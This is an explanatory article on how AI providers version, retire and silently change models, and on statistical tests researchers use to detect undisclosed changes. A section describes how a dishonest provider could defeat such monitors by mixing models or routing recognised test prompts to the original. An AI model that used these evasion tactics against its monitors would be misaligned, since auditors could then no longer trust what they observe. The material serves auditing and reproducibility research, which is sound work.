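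A model's output can also change when its provider changes a default setting. In August 2026, xAI changed the default quality of its grok-imagine-image-2.0 model from "medium" to "auto", according to its *Release Notes*. Customers who relied on the default could then get different images from the same model. The change did not affect customers who had set the quality themselves, so it is worth pinning settings as well as the model version.

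Emails reach people who never read documentation, but they can be wrong or go to only some of the customers affected. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces a retirement email and opens with a correction that one of the models is not being retired. Anthropic emails customers who actively use a retiring model through its own interface but tells those who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves, according to its *Model deprecations*.

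Without a change log, outsiders who monitor a card have to work out which edits matter. ConductAtlas' *Version history* lists 11 edits to the web page of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card between July 9 and August 20, 2026. All of them affected formatting or links to other articles and left the safety content unchanged, so an automatic alert for edits to that page would have produced only false alarms.

### What the companies promise

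The four companies' written policies differ most in how much warning they give and in what happens to requests for a retired model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Gemini API | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How aliases move | chat-latest follows ChatGPT | Older models' aliases lead to the newest snapshot; newer models' IDs are fixed | "Latest" names move with each release, after two weeks' notice by email | Automatically, to the next version |
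| Minimum warning before retirement | Six months; three for specialised models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for public models | Two weeks for previews | None stated in its release notes or retirement guide |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Often go to a newer model | Often go to a newer model |

Anthropic makes the clearest promise about names, which is that the weights and configuration behind each model ID won't change. Google makes no firm promise that its stable models won't change. OpenAI and xAI offer dated names to customers who need consistency, but in its announcements of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI gives only undated names and doesn't say whether the versions behind them will stay fixed.

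OpenAI promises the longest warning before retiring a model but hasn't always given it. It announced the retirement of GPT-5 and o3 six months ahead, as its policy requires, but gave customers only three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, to stop using the last GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots. The policy allows a faster schedule for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's retirement page lists no such reason for these models.

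Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus in 2025, but each of its five notices in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. It partly makes up for this by publishing the earliest date on which each current model could be retired. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, that date is September 22, 2027.

Google's policy gives customers the least protection for stable models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on August 13, 2026, and began redirecting requests for it eight weeks later, on October 8, with no earlier warning in its release notes. In March, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days after announcing the date, less than the two weeks' notice it now promises for previews.

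Google's statements about Gemini 2.5 were also of little use for planning. On September 18, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". According to Releasebot, it announced the December redirection of 2.5 Pro on November 2, along with a redirection of 2.5 Flash.

On Google's Vertex AI, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud, while Google's Gemini API often sends the request to another model.

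xAI has redirected even a dated name. Since May 15, 2026, requests for grok-4-0709 have gone to Grok 4.3 with low reasoning effort, as xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* explains. A customer who pinned the old model and missed the notice now gets a different model, with different reasoning settings and prices, and sees no error.

None of these retirement policies covers system prompts. Anthropic has published dated versions of its chat app's prompts since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the unauthorized change of May 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes don't include the text of its prompts, so users can't tell whether a change in tone came from new instructions or new weights.

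The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, has tried to score such policies. Its first edition, in 2023, rated companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, three of which covered whether a company disclosed how it numbers versions, a change log for the model and a retirement policy. In the 2025 edition, the average score across all topics was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and xAI scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly added companies.

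These totals cover topics from training data to energy use, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company handles updates badly. Yes-or-no questions also can't show whether a company follows its policy. OpenAI could get credit for its six-month rule even though it gave GPT-4o's customers half that time.

### The cost to research

When a company retires a version, researchers can no longer check earlier results on it. Anthropic retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025, about a year after releasing the newer one. Outsiders can no longer use its service to repeat the government institutes' jailbreak tests or to find out why the newer version refused fewer toxic prompts. Researchers can test GPT-4o's November 2024 snapshot, over which Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI disagree, only until January 14, 2027.

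Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies when it retires them. It has committed to preserving the models' weights long term and hopes to make old models publicly available again. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Neither company's approach guarantees that university researchers can repeat an experiment on a retired model.

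A paper that names only an alias has a similar problem even while the models are still available. "Gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 19. A paper that reports tests of this alias "in spring 2026" could contain results from either model or a mix of both.

Automatic redirection makes this worse. Suppose a team tests a model every week for three months, and in week seven the company redirects the model's name to another model. The team may report a sudden change in one model's behaviour when it has tested two. An error message would have interrupted the study but left the first six weeks of data usable.

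*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir et al., 2025) suggests that research using commercial LLMs is hard to repeat. It examined 86 software engineering papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen had used OpenAI models and shared their materials, but only five of those were fit to repeat. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible. Changes to the models were only part of the problem, because many papers' shared materials were also inadequate.

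Newer models also offer less control over randomness. A setting called "temperature" controls how randomly a model picks words, and researchers often set it to zero so that answers vary less. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures, Google began phasing the setting out in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. A team that has to move to a replacement model may therefore be unable to keep its original settings.

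Researchers can limit the damage by recording the model name they requested, the model name in each reply, the date, all settings and any system prompt. They should also publish the model's raw answers where possible, so that others can regrade them after the model is no longer available.

### An example notice

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier, is about to move its customers from the May 2025 version to the September one. A notice that serves developers and researchers could look like this:

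| Item | Notice |
|---|---|
| Versions | heron-2025-09-08 replaces heron-2025-05-20 |
| Dates | Available by name from September 8, 2025. The alias "heron" and the Heron app move to it on September 22. |
| Services affected | The app and all software that requests "heron". Nothing changes for software that requests a dated name. |
| What changed | New post-training for shorter answers. The base model, system prompt and filters are the same. |
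| Tests rerun on both versions | Refusals, jailbreaks, sycophancy and long conversations about self-harm |
| Results carried forward | Biology and cyberattack tests from May, when scores were far below the warning levels |
| Known regressions | Safe answers to harmful requests fell from 98.0% to 96.5%, with 1,000 prompts per version. |
| Keeping the old version | Request heron-2025-05-20 until at least March 23, 2026. After it retires, requests will return an error. App users can't keep it. |
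| Full results | Addendum to the Heron card, with a link |

The company should email this to every customer whose software requested "heron" in the past few months, and post it at a permanent address that researchers can cite. App users need only a short message when they open Heron on September 22: "Heron has a new version. Its answers are shorter, and it did slightly worse on one safety test. See what changed."

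## Detecting a change that was not announced

A notice like Heron's depends on the company knowing that the model has changed and deciding to tell people. Without a notice, outsiders have only the model's answers, which vary even when the model stays the same, because the software picks words partly at random. If a model answers "yes" to a question seven times out of ten on Monday and five times out of ten on Friday, it may have changed, or the difference may be chance. A tester has to work out whether the two batches of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

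### Comparing two batches of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a general method in which a tester sends each prompt in a fixed set to the model several times and saves the answers. Later, the tester sends the same prompts with the same settings and measures how much the new answers differ from the old ones. The method can also compare a company's service with a trusted copy of the model.

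The measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

- P and Q are the two distributions of answers to a prompt, meaning how likely each possible answer is before and after.
- y and y′ are two separate answers from P, and z and z′ are two separate answers from Q.
- k, called the kernel, is a score for how similar two answers are.
- E is the average over all the pairs of answers that could occur.

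The first two terms measure the average similarity between answers within each batch, and the last measures the average similarity between answers from different batches. If the model hasn't changed, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the tester compares only answers to the same prompt, then averages the results.

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time before an update and 50% of the time after it, and otherwise answers "no". The simplest kernel gives 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't, so each average is the chance of a match:

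- two answers from before: 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58
- two answers from after: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50
- one answer from each: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50.

The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. This is a squared distance, equal to the squared change in "yes" plus the squared change in "no".

In practice, a tester doesn't know the true percentages, and two batches from an unchanged model will rarely match exactly. A permutation test shows how much difference to expect by chance. The tester pools the answers from both batches, splits them at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits that gave a distance at least as large as the original one.

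If the model answers "yes" seven times out of ten before and five times out of ten after, about 65% of reshuffles give a difference at least that large, so there is no evidence of a change. If it answers "yes" 70 times out of 100 before and 50 times out of 100 after, only about 0.6% of reshuffles give a difference at least that large, which is strong evidence of a change.

Exact matching works badly for long answers, because even an unchanged model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues got better results with a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. They used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The changes included quantization, which stores a model's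 weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text.

The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, even though its prompts had nothing to do with code. This helps outsiders, who don't know what a developer has retrained a model to do and so can't choose prompts to match.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's services differed from the original Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

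These results show that companies hosting someone else's model may alter it without saying so. They are not evidence about developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The weights of those developers' models aren't public, so a tester has no reference copy and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), running that test every hour would cost about $146 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $0.14 for the paper's own method. That method uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which some services return along with the text.

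Suppose an update lowers the probability of "yes" from 70% to 69%. A tester who sees only the model's answers would need tens of thousands of them to detect the change reliably, whereas the log-probability shows it almost directly. Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process each request alongside different traffic, so the method averages several readings and applies a permutation test.

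The researchers sent only the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models and scored each method on a scale from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and model equality testing, an older method, scored 0.670. Model equality testing did worse here than in its original study partly because many of these alterations were tiny, some as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

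Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no change between June and December 2025, which is good evidence that pinning it worked. GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform showed a suspected change. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so some of the 37 may be false alarms.

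The main limit of this method is that it needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) came close to that sensitivity using text alone. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose its most likely token, and searched for prompts on which two tokens were almost tied. On such a prompt, tiny variations in the computation make the answer switch between the two. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

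Hourly monitoring with five of these prompts would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method scored 0.9 on an expanded set of altered models. In a 23-day trial on 53 live services, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one.

However, the trial excluded expensive models, and the method needs a temperature at or near zero. Some of the newest models no longer accept a custom temperature, so the method may not work on the models that safety researchers most want to monitor.

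*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that avoids that problem. It asks a model to pick at random from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours. Models favour some options over others, and the favoured options differ between models. The test sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored set of 1,000 answers per prompt.

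The researchers ran it on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In a closer study of four, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. But they replaced one whole model with another in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a light round of post-training released under an existing name.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
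| Model equality testing | Text | $146 a year, hourly | Score of 0.670 on small alterations |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Score of 0.915 on the same alterations |
| Near-tied prompts | Text, with temperature near zero | $2.20 a year, hourly | Score of 0.9 on an expanded set |
| Simple choices | Text | $0.003 to $0.048 per test | Over 99.5% correct on swaps of whole models |

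### How a provider could defeat a test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that secretly swap in a cheaper model. Asking a model what it is doesn't work well, because models can rarely identify their exact size or version, and a provider can use the system prompt to make them give a false name. Quantizing a model barely changed its benchmark scores, and classifiers trained to recognise a model's style distinguished quantized models from the originals no better than chance.

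Providers can also hide a swap by mixing models. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantized model and the rest from the original, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. The power falls because the squared MMD shrinks to q² of its full value when a share q of the answers comes from a second model. At 20%, only 4% is left.

A provider that recognises the test prompts can send just those to the original model. This is easiest with odd or repetitive requests, such as the letter "x" every hour. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to spot because it sends 100 ordinary-looking prompts, once each. The tester runs a copy of the model on their own computer and checks how typical each of the provider's answers is of the copy's answers, so the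 test works only for models with public weights.

The provider can also withhold the information a test needs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token tests there. OpenAI's own service still allowed them, and there is no sign that the company was trying to prevent monitoring.

Special hardware that can prove which software and weights are running is probably the most reliable safeguard against a dishonest provider, but the provider has to agree to install it. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, the hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was busy.

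Evasion is mainly a concern with resellers, which save money on every request they send to a cheaper model. A developer that updates its own model has less to gain from recognising test prompts, and would risk a scandal if caught. Researchers who monitor a developer's own service more often have trouble working out what an alarm means.

### What an alarm can't show

The tests detect a change in answers, which can happen without a change to the model. In August and September 2025, for example, three infrastructure bugs affected Claude's answers. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic blamed the bugs alone and denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

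The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two of the bugs. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and got worse from August 29. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5.

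A customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 could therefore have received worse answers even though the weights had not changed. A customer who detected this through testing might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had replaced the model.

The test could also have missed the problem. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) note that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 at their peak. By the q² rule, a fault that affects 16% of answers produces less than 3% of the squared distance it would produce if it affected all of them, so detecting it would take roughly 40 times as many answers. Most requests were still getting normal answers, which helps explain the weeks of mixed complaints from users.

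Other detected changes can have even more mundane causes. The monitoring system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues traced one apparent difference to a missing space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the rate of alarms from model equality testing from 100% to 21%.

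A product can also get worse without triggering an alert. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made the software keep clearing it on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that this was one of three faults in the product, none of which affected the weights or the API. Someone testing the same model through the API would therefore not have found them.

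An alarm also does not show whether safety has improved or declined, because swapping the old and new answers gives the same MMD. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions while GPT-3.5 became more willing, and a test of this kind could have raised the same alarm for both.

The size of the distance is also a poor guide to how much the change matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between MMD and differences in coding accuracy. A new tendency to start answers with "Certainly" could produce a large distance, while a test that asks the model to pick numbers or colours would miss a loosened filter on questions about weapons. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing a test shows only that the test found no difference in the answers it compared.

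### A monitoring routine for a research group

Suppose a group plans to study a model's refusals for a year and wants to know if the model changes during that time. The group could combine these methods into the following routine.

1. **Fix the requests.** Use the developer's own API, a dated model name where there is one, and the same settings every day. Save every reply with its date and model name.
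2. **Choose the daily prompts.** Send five simple-choice prompts 50 times each. Add ten prompts that the model refuses about half the time, and send each of those ten times. Like near-tied prompts, they are sensitive to small shifts, and they can also reveal changes to filters. Keep all the prompts private.
3. **Collect a baseline.** Over at least a week, and at different times of day, gather 1,000 answers to each choice prompt and 200 to each refusal prompt. Run the group's full safety tests in the same week and save the raw answers, because the old version may be gone when the group needs it for comparison.
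4. **Test each day's answers against the baseline.** Run one permutation test on the choices and another on the refusals.
5. **Investigate an alarm, then rerun the safety tests.** Afterwards, collect a new baseline, so that the old change doesn't keep setting off the alarm.

The group needs to choose the alarm threshold carefully because it will run hundreds of tests. If it raised an alarm at every p-value below 0.05, each daily test would produce about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. The usual correction, dividing 0.05 by the year's 365 runs, gives a daily threshold of about 0.00014, but a permutation test needs tens of thousands of reshuffles to measure a p-value that small.

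A simpler rule is to raise an alarm only when the same test gives a p-value below 0.01 on two days in a row. For an unchanged model, the chance of this on any pair of consecutive days is about one in 10,000. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 4% for each test, or 7% for the two tests combined. The rule delays an alarm by a day and does not detect faults that last only a few hours.

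It can also miss a small, lasting change that rarely produces two such days in a row. Leshin and colleagues handle this by adding up the evidence from every test since the last baseline. Their system took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, but it detected larger changes in the first round after they occurred. A group that expects subtle updates should use a method like theirs.

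When an alarm goes off, the group should look for the cause before drawing conclusions about the model. Finding the cause is much easier if the group has been running the same prompts on a second model from the same company as a control.

| What the group finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model name in the replies changed too | The company moved an alias or redirected a name |
| The control model shifted on the same day | A change to shared servers, filters or settings |
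| The shift appears on only one cloud platform | A change to that platform's software or hardware |
| The answers return to the baseline within days | A temporary fault, or an update that the company withdrew |
| None of these | Possibly new weights, which only the company can confirm |

The group then reruns its safety tests whatever the cause of the change, because a serving fault or a new filter can alter what users receive as much as retraining can. It can follow the earlier procedure for comparing two versions, using the saved answers in place of the old version. If the result is unclear, adding questions will probably help more than improving the grader, because most of the noise in Kaplan's experiments came from variation in the models' answers, not from the AI grader.

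The daily choice prompts would cost about $18 a year for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $13 for GPT-6 Sol, at the prices Miao and colleagues report. The refusal prompts would add to that, since their answers are longer. A university group could afford this for several models and publish the dates of its alarms so that other researchers can check whether their results span a change.

People who use only a chat app can't run this routine, because the app adds its own system prompt, memory and routing to each conversation. If a company updates only the version in its app, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-4o in April 2025, API monitoring won't detect the change.
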